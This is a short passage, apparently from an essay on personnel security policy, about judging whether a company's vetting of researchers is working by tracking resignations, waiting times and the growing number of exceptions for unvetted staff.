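The company should interpret resignations with similar care, since people leave for many reasons and a small team may lose two foreign researchers by chance. It should compare departures and waiting times over at least a year, and ask people who leave whether the restrictions affected their decision.

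A growing number of exceptions for unvetted staff is the clearest warning that the split is failing. If 120 researchers have passed vetting and another 300 have standing permission to see the same material, the company has investigated fewer than a third of the people it trusts with that material. It should withdraw the permissions people don't need and vet everyone who keeps one.
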